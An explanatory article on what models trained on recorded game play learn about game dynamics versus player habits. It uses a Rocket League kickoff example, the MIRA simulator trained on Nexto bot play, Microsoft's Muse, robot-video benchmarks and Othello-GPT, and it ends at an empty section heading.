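# What models learn from large records of expert play beyond the moves they are trained to predict

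## What a record of play contains and what a model can learn from it

Learning from recorded play is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model on logs of games played by people or bots. The log may be a list of chess moves, a flight simulator's record of every push on the stick, or thousands of hours of screen video with the player's key presses. In every case, the model receives the play so far and is trained only to predict the next move, key press or frame of video in the log. Researchers call that next item the label and a recorded stretch of play a demonstration.

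Predicting moves doesn't require a model to know how the game works, but some models learn this anyway. Their internal activations track a board that they never received as input, or they beat the players whose games they were trained on. Other models predict the next move almost perfectly but still have the rules or the map wrong. Researchers want to know whether a model has learned how actions affect the game, regardless of who takes them, or only what these particular players tended to do. A record of play mixes the two, and a simple calculation shows why they can be hard to separate.

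### One log, three models

Three lines from the log of a made-up game, in which cars knock a ball into a goal, might look like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Car at rest, ball at center | Boost | Car moving fast, ball at center |
| Car moving fast, ball at center | Jump | Car in the air, ball at center |
| Car in the air, ball at center | Steer left | Car on the ground, ball rolling toward the goal |

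A model trained to predict the action from the state learns a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A model trained to predict the next state from the current state and the action learns the dynamics, p(s'|s,a), which describe how the world changes when someone takes action a in state s. A researcher who has only video has no record of the actions, so the model learns to predict the next state from the current state alone, p(s'|s). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same division, using one set of recordings as the source of examples for all three. Zhu also notes that people use the term "world model" loosely. In its narrower sense, it means a model that predicts what happens next given the past and the actions, but researchers also use it for an internal representation that tracks the true state of a game.

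Unlike the table, real logs rarely contain the state. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games, or about 600 million screen images, each paired with the player's keyboard and mouse input. A single image doesn't show how fast things are moving or what is behind the camera, so models usually get a sequence of past images in place of the state s.

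One identity connects the policy, the dynamics and the plain predictor:

p(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · p(s'|s,a)

The probability of reaching s' is a sum over actions of how often the players choose each action times how likely that action is to lead to s'. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses an integral instead of a sum, for actions that vary continuously. The players' policy supplies the weights, so a predictor that matches this probability exactly has learned an average over what these players do. Nobody can recover each action's contribution from that average alone.

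The car game could have two versions. In one, the boost button works and players press it at 99% of kickoffs. In the other, the button does nothing and the car launches itself at 99% of kickoffs. Video of the kickoffs has the same statistics in both versions, so a next-frame predictor will learn the same thing from either unless something else on the screen reveals the key press. The difference appears only when the players change. If a new group presses boost at half of kickoffs, the car will launch at 50% of kickoffs in the first version and still at 99% in the second.

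### The kickoff in numbers

Logging the button and giving it to the model as an input makes it possible to learn the dynamics, but the training may do very little to encourage this.

When a model gives probability q to what actually happens, its training loss is −log₂ q bits. Suppose that boosting always sends the car off fast and holding back always leaves it at rest, and that the log contains 1,000 kickoffs, 990 of them with a boost. A model that ignores the button minimizes its loss by giving "fast" a probability of 0.99 every time. Its loss is 0.0145 bits on each of the 990 boosts and 6.64 bits on each of the ten other kickoffs, about 81 bits in all. A model that has learned what the button does has zero loss. Learning this therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.08 bits per kickoff, and most of that reduction comes from ten examples.

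In general, reading the action can lower the average loss by at most the entropy of the action, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s), because an action cannot carry more information about the next state than it carries in total. The toy game reaches this limit because it has no randomness, and the gain is smaller in a noisier game.

| Share of kickoffs with a boost | Most that reading the button can save |
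|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

A model of video frames has to learn those 0.08 bits along with everything else it must get right, so it may well learn them late or never. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like this failure in a simulator of the car-football game Rocket League, which makes the car boost at kickoff even when the player holds back.

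The last row of the table is different in kind. If the players always boost, π(hold back|s) is zero, and the term p(s'|s, hold back) drops out of the sum. Any prediction about a car that doesn't boost would then fit the log equally well, even after another million kickoffs by the same players. A model would have to learn the right prediction from other data, most plausibly from midfield play, where players do let go of the button and the record shows what follows.

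### Coverage

The coverage of a log is how fully it includes the different actions that someone could take in each state. It depends on combinations of state and action, some of which may hardly ever occur even when every state and every action is familiar on its own.

Nam and colleagues built their benchmark around such combinations. In Push-T, one of their training tasks, an agent pushes a block to a target position. Experts who are far from the block move toward it, so in the recordings being far away nearly always goes with approaching. In the test task, Avoid-T, the agent must move around while staying clear of the block, using positions and movements that all occur in the training data. A world model trained on Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T. To see why, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. Across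 four environments, it changed less in the regions where the experts' goal dictated their behavior, as one would expect from the kickoff arithmetic.

That only partly explains the Avoid-T failure. When the researchers replaced the images with exact coordinates, planning in open space held up or improved, so part of the problem was interpreting unfamiliar images. The coordinates did not fix the failures on tasks in which the agent has to touch and move things, where the prediction error often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Free movement works much the same way everywhere, so a model can apply what it learns in one place to another, but the effect of a push depends on exactly where the contact happens.

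Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that gaps in coverage are the main reason world models produce fluent but false futures. One such failure is a predicted future that hardly depends on the action. To detect it, they shuffle the actions among recorded clips and divide the resulting prediction error by the ordinary error. A ratio near 1 means that the actions have little effect on the model's predictions. They took a model trained on 200 simulated tasks, continued its training on 50 recordings per task, and varied how the actions in those recordings were chosen. On ten new tasks, the ratio was 1.55 with recordings in which nobody pressed anything, 2.00 with random inputs, 2.04 with an expert policy and 2.42 with people at a keyboard.

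Half of the test clips came from human play, which may inflate that last figure. When a planner used the model to choose actions, training on expert recordings and training on human recordings both gave a score of 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on random inputs gave only 0.228, presumably because random play tries many actions but rarely reaches interesting situations. Training on all the sources together gave the highest score, 0.390.

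Even a record with good coverage can still mislead a model, because players may react to things that were never logged. For example, if a player hears an opponent coming from behind and jumps just before the collision, but the log has no sound, the data will associate jumping with getting hit. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines this problem in sequence models that choose actions, and calls it a "delusion" when a model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden situation. The solution is to treat the action as an intervention, which is imposed from outside and so gives no evidence about its causes, but this requires knowing the causal structure. If there is no such hidden factor, the model can safely use ordinary prediction from the action.

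However large a log is, it never contains two different actions from the same moment, which also limits what a model can learn from it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model of ordinary transitions cannot, on its own, determine what would have happened in a particular recorded event if the player had acted differently and chance factors, such as a gust of wind or a bounce, had stayed the same. The model can learn the average effect of changing the action, and the paper's method adds that average to the recorded outcome. This works to the extent that the change has the same effect every time.

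### Behavior cloning

Most models that learn to play games from logs use behavior cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to output the action that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximize Σ log π_θ(a|h), summed over the log, where a is the action taken and h is the history up to that moment. The objective includes no score or reward. If the log mixes several players, the policy approximates the mixture.

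*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists work by Widrow and Smith from 1964 and by Chambers and Michie from 1969 among the early studies of this idea, and treats a 1988 road-following network as the seminal one. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes that network, which had 29 hidden units between a camera and laser image of the road and 45 possible steering directions. It drove a van along 400 meters of wooded path at half a meter per second. Its 1,200 training images came from a program that drew roads, and Pomerleau planned to train it on a human driver later. He already saw that this would be difficult because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so a log of good driving contains no examples of getting back there.

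The difficulty is serious because a policy's errors compound when it is used. A small error takes it slightly off the recorded path, where it is a little less reliable, and the next error takes it further. The same thing happens to a world model in a rollout, a sequence made by feeding the model's predictions back to it step after step. Yue and colleagues deal with this much as Pomerleau suggested. They let their policy play until it got stuck, had a person steer it back, and added these corrections to the training data, where they make up less than 1% of the total.

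Flight simulators supplied the first large logs. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut and three colleagues modified a simulator to record what a pilot did, then turned the log into an autopilot. Three people each flew the same plan thirty times, from takeoff through two turns to landing, and produced about 90,000 events (Bain and Sammut, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, 2001). Each event paired a control action with readings such as airspeed, altitude and compass heading. Pilots respond to something they noticed a second or more earlier, or to something they expect, and the log cannot show what it was, so the researchers had to decide which readings to pair with each action. They chose readings from some time before it.

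They then had a program build decision trees, chains of if-then rules, separately for each pilot, because people hold an aircraft level in different ways. One tree for takeoff amounts to a rule to pull back hard on the stick if the nose is less than four degrees up and the plane is moving. The finished autopilot flew very smoothly because cutting the small branches off the trees had removed the pilots' inconsistencies and their corrections after lapses of attention, which Bain and Sammut call a "clean-up effect". But it could fail entirely in a situation outside the recorded flights, because its rules did not represent the purpose of the actions they prescribed.

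### Three senses of "beyond the labels"

People who say that a model learned more than its training data contained may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that the model represents something that nobody recorded. A transcript of an Othello game lists the squares where the players put their discs, but doesn't show the board, where discs change color after every move. If a network's activations nevertheless encode the color of each square, the network has computed this missing information because it helps predict the moves.

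They may mean that the model performs better than the recorded players. Zhu correctly lists the lack of an explicit mechanism for improving on the demonstrations as a weakness of behavior cloning, but the autopilot shows that improvement can happen without one. When mistakes are scattered but good decisions are consistent, a model that follows the common pattern leaves out most of the mistakes. This cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes.

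Or they may mean that the model behaves correctly in situations the recorded players were never in, such as after a kickoff without boost or from a position no sensible player would reach. This sense matters most for telling dynamics from habits, because habits give no guidance in those situations.

A model can have one of these without the others. The autopilot flew more smoothly than the pilots it learned from, but failed outside their flight plan. A network that learned from terrible players could track an Othello board perfectly and still choose terrible moves.

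### How researchers test for each

The standard test in machine learning is to keep some games out of training and measure how well the model predicts them. Success shows that the model has not merely memorized its data, but it is weak evidence about anything else, because the held-out games come from the same players with the same habits. In the kickoff example, a model that takes no account of the button scores within 0.08 bits of a perfect one. Policies have a similar problem. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scored well on recorded data but played badly until its past inputs were hidden from it. This is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy predicts an action from something that accompanies the action's cause, here the previous key press.

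A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from another model's internal activations, as Hu and colleagues do for the position of the ball. Researchers keep probes simple, often linear, because a powerful one could work out the answer by itself. If a simple probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the probe cannot show that the model uses it.

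Researchers test whether a model uses information by changing an input or an internal activation and checking whether the output changes as the true rules require. Shuffling the actions is a crude test that shows only whether the model reacts. The model may react strongly but wrongly, or it may be right to barely react because the action makes no difference at that point. A better test compares the model's output with the true outcomes, which a simulator can provide by running forward twice from the same moment with different actions.

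*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) does this and keeps the cases where the two actions lead to visibly different images. The world model still responded weakly to the change of action. A random nudge to its encoded state, of the same size as the true difference, changed its output much more, so the network could respond but made little use of the action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, describe a related failure they call "counterfactual collapse", in which the predicted futures look plausible but do not distinguish between actions with different consequences. Their measure of how well a model separates such futures correlated with planning success at 0.94 or higher across five classes of model.

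Editing a network's activations can put it in a state that it would never reach in actual play, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

The remaining test is to let the model play, or let someone play inside it, under conditions that the log does not contain, such as a new opponent, an odd starting position or a different goal. This is the most direct check of whether a policy can handle situations that the recorded players never faced. It is less direct evidence about whether a model has learned the game's dynamics, because an error in the model affects play more in some games than in others. Nam and colleagues found that lower prediction error could fail to bring better planning when the agent moves through open space, where many routes lead to the goal and a planner needs to find only one. In a simple task with two rooms and a changed route, their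 image-based models predicted the new paths better than the old ones but planned worse.

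## Rocket League bots: a simulator that also learned to play

MIRA, the simulator that makes the car boost at kickoff even when the player holds back, is a neural network with 5 billion parameters and no game engine. It simulates Rocket League, a game in which two teams of two drive rocket-powered cars and try to knock a giant ball into each other's goal. MIRA takes the last two seconds of video from all four players' screens, along with the keys they are pressing, and generates the next moment of video for each screen. General Intuition, an AI company, and Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, built it with the game's owner, Epic Games, and released it in July 2026. It generates 20 frames a second on a single graphics processor, so people can play in it from a web browser.

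The same bot drove every car in MIRA's training data, so all the habits in that data have a single known source. This makes MIRA useful for distinguishing what a model has learned about the game's dynamics from what it has learned about the player's habits. If a person at the keyboard does something the bot would never do and the simulated car responds correctly, imitation of the bot cannot explain the response.

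### Ten thousand hours of one bot

The bot is Nexto, which its developers trained by having it play against itself. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. According to *Lucy-SKG* (2023), a paper on a competing bot, Nexto was the highest-ranking Rocket League bot of its time and became notorious because people used it in ranked matches to beat top human players. MIRA's demonstrations are therefore expert play, although no human took part.

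Fifteen times a second, Nexto reads the exact position and velocity of the ball and every car from the game's memory rather than the screen, then decides how to steer, accelerate, jump and boost. Hu and colleagues, who built MIRA, translated these decisions into presses of nine keyboard keys and trained MIRA only on the keys and the video. They also logged the physics state 120 times a second, but used it only for evaluation.

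Recording took 26 days in May and June 2026 on 120 virtual machines. The training set contains 82,983 matches, or about 10,000 hours, divided evenly among three arenas. Each match has four synchronized recordings, one per player. Part of this material is public. General Intuition and Kyutai's *Rocket Science* lists 15,769 training matches, or about 2,000 hours, in four-second chunks with the keys and the physics state for every frame.

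The record is large but narrow. Hu and colleagues describe Nexto as deterministic, so for any exact state the record contains only one choice per car. A model that could work out that choice from the screen would gain nothing by reading the keys. MIRA presumably learned to use the keys because reading them is much easier than reproducing Nexto's decisions from video. It can also compare states that look nearly the same but in which Nexto acted differently.

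The team did collect more varied play in the last five days of recording, when they made some players press nothing or press random keys for stretches of a match. About 16.5% of all recorded matches contain at least one such player. However, they trained every model in the paper only on matches without this noise, so nobody knows yet how much the more varied play would have helped.

### How MIRA predicts the next frame

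MIRA predicts a compressed version of the video instead of pixels. A separate network, the codec, compresses the video using DINOv3, an image network from Meta that had already learned general visual features from other images. The codec averages features from several layers of DINOv3 and shrinks the result. Two frames of a 288-by-512-pixel view become one 9-by-16 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, a 192-fold reduction. A decoder turns the grids back into video.

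The choice of codec made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues trained models directly on pixels, the generated video drifted into shapeless texture within about a second. A codec trained from scratch on Rocket League alone reproduced real frames more sharply, but the world model built on it generated worse video. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 22.5 instead of 10.7. The team thinks the pretrained network helps because it gives similar scenes similar codes, so a slightly wrong prediction still corresponds to a sensible scene. If so, part of MIRA's ability comes from images outside the record of play.

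The world model itself works on the compressed frames. If z stands for a compressed frame, a for the keys, and the superscript for the four players, it learns

p(z¹⁻⁴ₜ₊₁ | z¹⁻⁴≤ₜ , a¹⁻⁴≤ₜ)

This is the dynamics p(s'|s,a) with a stretch of video in place of the state and four players' keys in place of one action. MIRA learns it by flow matching. During training, the researchers mix the true next frame z₁ with random noise z₀ to get z_τ = τz₁ + (1 − τ)z₀, where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to output z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the true frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts.

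Hu and colleagues stack the four players' views in one grid, which lets the network compare them at every step. All four players' keys affect how the network processes every part of the grid. The input doesn't mark which keys move which car on which screen, so the network has to learn this from the recordings. It evidently does, because when one car destroys another in the simulation, the attacker's screen displays "DEMOLITION", the victim's fills with an explosion, and a teammate across the field sees a distant puff of smoke.

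During play, MIRA predicts each new frame from frames it generated itself, so its errors could compound. A model trained only on clean recorded frames has no practice with such errors. The team therefore uses diffusion forcing, which adds a different random amount of noise to each frame of a training clip, so that the network learns to predict from imperfect frames. In a comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, the image score after four seconds (lower is better) was 32.5 without the noise and 10.7 with it. Over five minutes the gap grew to about tenfold. Although MIRA trains only on four-second clips, its video stays stable for the full five minutes that the team measured, and they have seen sessions continue for hours. This stability shows that the video keeps looking like Rocket League, which could happen even if the car ignored the player.

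### Playing for absent players

Hu and colleagues sometimes replace a player's keys with an "unknown" marker during training. For the model behind the demo, they hide each player's keys with 10% probability. If the draws are independent, about a third of the training examples lack at least one player's keys (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The network still has to predict all four screens. One person can therefore play in the demo while MIRA drives the other three cars, which move and compete for the ball much as real players would.

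The paper describes this as emulating a "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. The training objective suggests a simpler description. Suppose that player 1's keys are missing. The correct prediction is then

p(z' | z, a², a³, a⁴) = Σ π(a¹ | z, a², a³, a⁴) · p(z' | z, a¹, a², a³, a⁴)

where z is the recent video and the sum covers every combination of keys that player 1 might press. The weights π are Nexto's habits, as far as the four screens and the other players' keys reveal them. The network cannot predict the missing player's car well without learning these habits, and it learns the other factor from clips in which all the keys are visible. When it generates a frame without player 1's keys, it in effect picks an action about as often as Nexto would and displays the result. This is behavior cloning with video frames as the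 labels instead of key presses.

The result is still notable because MIRA had no separate policy to train. But this record couldn't teach a model much about minds. A common test of theory of mind is whether someone can predict what a person with a false belief will do. Nexto reads the true state from the game's memory, so it is never wrong about where the ball is. All four cars also run the same program, so there are no differences in knowledge or playing style to infer. A model that predicts actions directly from the scene would therefore predict Nexto's play just as accurately as one that represents what each player believes.

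Hu and colleagues also stress that MIRA recovers the bot's decisions from pixels alone, although Nexto receives the full game state. The four screens together make up for much of this difference, since they show most of the field and each player's remaining boost. The evidence that MIRA imitates Nexto well is informal and consists of the cars playing plausibly. A stricter test would hide a player's keys at many recorded moments and count how often MIRA's car does what Nexto did.

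MIRA has therefore learned to predict both the effects of a player's keys and what Nexto would do. These predictions agree when Nexto is driving but differ when a person takes over. MIRA should then follow the person's keys rather than what Nexto would do.

### Does the model track the ball?

Hu and colleagues first looked for the game's physics inside MIRA by training a linear probe to predict the state of the ball and cars from the network's activations. They tested five versions of the model, with between 100 million and 5 billion parameters. The probe's error in predicting the ball's position fell steadily with model size, from 2,130 units in the smallest to 1,448 in the largest.

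A unit is one centimeter in the game's world, so the largest model's error is still about 14 meters. The arena is roughly 82 meters wide and 102 meters long, and the ball is less than 2 meters across. Always guessing the center of the arena would give an average error of about 36 meters if the ball were equally likely to be anywhere. The probe's estimate is therefore good enough to show roughly which part of the field the ball is in, but not whether a car is about to hit it. The network may well hold more precise information in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

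The improvement with size is also hard to interpret because larger versions of MIRA have wider layers, which give the probe more numbers to work with. This alone could reduce its error. The ball is usually visible on at least one screen, too, so some of what the probe reads was already in the input.

A second probe, a small neural network, reads the position, orientation and velocity of the ball and all four cars. The researchers trained it on activations from real footage and applied it while MIRA was generating its own video. According to Hu and colleagues, its readings confirm that the generated cars and ball follow the true physics. This is better evidence about dynamics than the first probe provides, because it concerns the future MIRA produces. But the key presses in this test came from the recordings, so it covers only situations in which Nexto behaved as it normally does.

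### Measuring whether the keys work

Video can look realistic even if it ignores the player, so Hu and colleagues devised a measure called the action recoverability ratio, or ARR. They trained another probe to watch 0.4 seconds of real video and detect which of the nine controls the player was using. Then they gave the world model the start of a recorded clip and the recorded keys, let it generate the rest, and ran the probe on the result. For each action a,

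ARR(a) = AP_gen(a) / AP_recon(a)

AP is average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks moments when the player used a control above moments when they didn't. AP_gen is the score on generated video, and AP_recon is the score on the real clip after the codec has compressed and decompressed it. ARR is AP_gen divided by AP_recon, which removes errors that come from the probe or the codec. At an ARR of 1, the player's actions are as easy to recognize in the generated video as in the decompressed real clip.

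A 1-billion-parameter model that generates one player's view reached an average of 0.91 across the nine controls. The two models that worked directly on pixels averaged 0.61 and 0.49.

These numbers need a baseline, because zero is not the bottom of the scale. A probe that guesses at random gets an average precision equal to the share of moments when the player uses the control, and Nexto holds the forward key most of the time. The probe's published results on real video make it possible to estimate the ARR of generated video that contains no trace of the keys:

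| Control | Share of 0.4-second windows with the control in use | AP on real video | Estimated ARR with no trace of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 83% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Boost | 35% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Jump | 22% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Reverse | 20% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Air-roll right | 19% | 0.76 | 0.25 |

This floor averages about 0.44 over all nine controls, so the weaker pixel model's 0.49 means almost no control. The 0.91 is about 84% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

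The floor also complicates Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model learns rare actions worse. They find that ARR is lower for controls that Nexto uses less often, with air-rolls and reverse lowest, and that the correlation between ARR and frequency is 0.82. But a rare control has a lower floor, so its ARR would be lower even if the model handled every control equally well. Alakazam's *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD* reports a similar pattern in an independent 1-billion-parameter reproduction of MIRA. When the developers sped the model up by generating each frame in two steps instead of eight, the recoverability of rare actions such as air-rolls fell first, and the average did not show the loss. The lower floor could explain some of that too. Rare actions are probably harder to learn, but ARR exaggerates the difference.

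ARR has another weakness as a test of dynamics. Nexto chose the recorded keys in the same situation the model is shown, so a model that ignored the keys and imitated Nexto would often show the right action anyway. To avoid this problem, the researchers applied the keys from one recording to the opening image of another. The keys then no longer fit the scene, so imitating Nexto would help little. Human raters judged which of two videos followed the keys more faithfully.

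The models rank in nearly the same order by ARR as by human ratings, with a correlation of 0.84 between the scores and 0.93 between the rankings. This makes it unlikely that ARR mainly measures imitation. However, the comparison included pixel-based models and unfinished checkpoints, and a high correlation is easier to get when the models differ so much in overall quality.

Hu and colleagues then used ARR to measure the effect of more data, training 1-billion-parameter models for the same number of steps on different amounts of play. With less than about 50 hours, both image quality and ARR collapsed. Above that, image quality leveled off, but ARR kept rising as the data grew toward 2,000 hours, the most that a run of this length could use. Within a single training run, too, the images became realistic long before the keys worked reliably. This fits the kickoff calculation, in which reading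 the button reduces the training loss only slightly. More hours of the same bot also contain more moments when it does something unusual in a familiar situation, and those moments teach a model what the keys do.

### When people take the keys

Nexto bots perform about 390 actions a minute with little variation. In a separate collection of about 5,000 hours of human clips, most players stay below 350, and their activity ranges from almost none to sudden bursts. Hu and colleagues report that MIRA still stays responsive and coherent when people control it from a keyboard. This is some of their better evidence that MIRA learned the game's dynamics, although it rests on their impressions of live play, not a measurement.

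They also left all four cars alone, and the cars neither drifted nor sped up. They argue that the model must have learned that a car moves only when something acts on it, because the bots are always in motion and no recording contains such a scene. But the training clips include kickoff countdowns, when the game holds all four cars in place. MIRA may have applied what it learned from those countdowns to the rest of the match, which would still be generalization, but from more similar examples.

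Unlike the cars, the ball tends to pick up speed and roll toward a goal if nobody touches it for a while. Hu and colleagues explain that a still ball is rare in the recordings, so the model predicts motion. If MIRA had learned a general rule that objects at rest stay at rest, the rule would apply to the ball as well as to the cars. MIRA seems instead to have learned a separate pattern for each, and the pattern for the ball reflects what usually happens in Nexto's matches.

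The player's own car also acts without a command. In roughly forty minutes of human play, the researchers counted about 80 uncommanded boosts and 30 uncommanded jumps, or one unwanted action about every 22 seconds. They call such failures rare, which is true as a share of the 48,000 frames generated in that time. The clearest case is the kickoff, which nearly every bot begins by boosting toward the ball.

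All of these errors resemble Nexto's play, as one would expect if the imitated policy sometimes overrides the keys. Hiding keys during training might make this worse, because it teaches the network to supply Nexto's actions when the keys are hidden. The network receives different inputs for "no keys pressed" and "keys unknown", but Nexto seldom releases every key, so the network has few examples from which to learn the difference. Researchers could check this by training a model without hidden keys and counting the uncommanded boosts. The lack of variety at kickoff may be enough to explain the problem on its own.

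An obvious next step would be to train on the noisy matches that the team left out, especially the stretches in which a player presses nothing. They might help less with the kickoff. Noisy players begin each round under Nexto's control, so if a round runs from one kickoff to the next, these matches also contain few kickoffs without a boost.

MIRA's behavior in very unfamiliar situations also reflects both the game's rules and its routines. If a player sits still inside the goal, which the bots never do, the four views can stop matching one another and turn into noise. They then recover without outside help, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a representation that stays consistent across the views. In the example they show, the views come back together on a goal replay, followed by a new kickoff with the cars in their usual places. The model recovered by moving to a sequence it had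 seen many thousands of times, which keeps the video coherent but isn't what the game would have done.

Other failures have more to do with memory. MIRA can use only two seconds of past video, and a goal replay lasts longer than that, so the replay never shows the goal that was just scored. The game clock can stick or even run backward. In one five-second stretch, it read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. Yet the message announcing the last thirty seconds appears when the displayed clock reaches thirty seconds, even if the clock is wrong, so MIRA has learned to link the message to the clock better than it has learned to keep time.

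Comparing MIRA with the real game could provide a more exact test than any of these. Researchers could start both from the same moment, give them a sequence of keys that Nexto would never choose, and measure how much the final positions of the cars and the ball differ between the two. For now, the best reading of the evidence is that MIRA has learned much of the game's dynamics in situations that Nexto's matches cover well, and relies on Nexto's habits where those matches offer little variety.

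### Muse, a model trained on human matches

Microsoft's Muse, also called WHAM, learned from human players. Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, published alongside the 2025 paper in *Nature*, says the training data came from online matches of Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four fighting game. The data contained more than a billion images with the players' controller actions, equal to over seven years of continuous play. Muse predicts both the next image and the next controller action, so its policy is an explicit part of the model, whereas MIRA's appears only in the video. A user can supply the actions and have Muse generate the images, or let it generate both.

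Muse learned to play in a recognizably human way. When Microsoft had it generate several continuations of the same second of play, the character took different routes to a jump pad and in some of them stayed near the starting point. Microsoft considers this variety a strength because it wants Muse to help game designers explore how people might play.

Muse also learned rare mechanics late. Microsoft gave a small version one second of real play and nine seconds of recorded actions, then compared the generated video with the real footage. After 100,000 training updates, the video was stable but did not reproduce flying, which players do relatively rarely. After a million updates, it did. Because this test compares the videos directly, ARR's floor does not complicate its support for the idea that rare actions take longer to learn.

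Records of human play have their own gaps. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster successor to Muse, trained on about a year of play on one Bleeding Edge map. Much of that play took place near the points where players enter the game and in the corridors leading away from them. To counter this, the researchers divided the map into cells, picked 1,000 starting points spread evenly across it, and kept the next hundred seconds of play from each. This gave them 28 hours of data with a single character.

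On 90-second generated videos, the model trained on these 28 curated hours scored better than the one trained on the full year, with a Fréchet Video Distance of 298.5 against 488.5 (lower is better). But a model trained on 28 randomly chosen hours did just as well, at 297.7, so the curated data's even coverage of the map doesn't explain the better score. The full-year model may have done worse partly because it had to learn all 13 characters, while the test used only the one in the curated data. Covering the map evenly did help on another measure. After 90 seconds, videos from the curated model resembled 61% of the real test clips, compared with 56% for the random one.

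Both measures compare generated video with ordinary recorded play, and neither tests whether an unusual action has the right effect. In MIRA, action-following kept improving with more data after image quality had levelled off. A day of play may therefore be too little to learn how a game responds to actions, even if it is enough to learn how the game looks.

### Larger models and failed actions

MIRA's images and ball-position readout both improved with model size, but results from *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) count against the idea that a large enough model would also stop ignoring the player. The benchmark, unrelated to MIRA despite its name, tests models that predict video of a robot handling objects. Almost all the recordings used to train such models show the robot succeeding, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know what the models predict when an action should fail.

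They started with actions that work, such as picking up an object, and altered them so that they shouldn't. The robot might grip too weakly, let go too early or overshoot the target. The opening image stayed the same. If the model still generated a success, they counted it as "optimism bias". Their hypothesis is that the model's prediction combines two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, action)

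The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is the effect of the particular action. If the recordings contain only successes, the first can outweigh the second. MIRA's kickoff boost fits the same description, except that what usually happens is Nexto's habit rather than the robot's success.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations. Three of the models that take precise motor commands came in two sizes, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters:

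| Model | Normal tasks completed, 2B | Normal tasks completed, 14B | Failures predicted correctly, 2B | Failures predicted correctly, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 14% | 18% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 92% | 92% | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 68% | 54% | 17.5% | 15.4% |

The larger models were not consistently better at following normal actions, and they were worse at predicting failures in all three pairs. The percentages in the last two columns look like fractions of about 39 test cases. If so, the first DreamDojo model went from 19 correctly predicted failures to 5, which is unlikely to be chance, while the declines in the other two are small enough to be chance. AI models scored the videos and agreed with human experts a little over 85% of the time. The results give good reason to doubt that size alone solves the problem, but only one pair clearly suggests that size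 makes it worse.

Additional training on successful recordings had a similar effect. DreamDojo-GR1 is DreamDojo after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot called GR-1. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the extra training raised the completion rate for normal tasks from 14% to 92% but cut the share of failures predicted correctly from 48.7% to 23.1%.

None of this contradicts the MIRA results. When Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they measured image quality, video quality and the ball-position readout. The ARR improvements they report came from more data and longer training.

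## Othello and chess transcripts: tracking a board the model never saw

Unlike MIRA's video, a list of moves doesn't show the state of the game, so a model that tracks the board must infer it from the moves. Researchers can check the inferred board square by square, because the moves and the rules determine the position.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal and three colleagues trained language models on chess moves and used their predictions to test whether the models tracked where the pieces were. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but too many possible games to memorize, and called their model Othello-GPT.

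### Legal moves from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs change color. A player with no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four center squares start with discs on them). The model gets no information about which squares are next to each other, or that there is a board. It predicts the next move from the moves so far.

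Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. The random games suit the question well because they contain no strategy or player habits to copy, so a model can only predict better by knowing more about the rules and the position. They also cover the game about as broadly as possible, since any legal move may turn up in any position.

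In new games, the top choice of the version trained on random play was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. A quarter of the game tree was therefore missing from its training data, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

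Games from the missing quarter reach some boards that also appeared in training through other sequences of moves. For example, C5, C6, D6 leads to the same position as D6, C6, C5. But the model receives only moves, so it can benefit from this overlap only by treating two different lists as equivalent, which is already a step toward tracking a board.

### Why the list alone isn't enough

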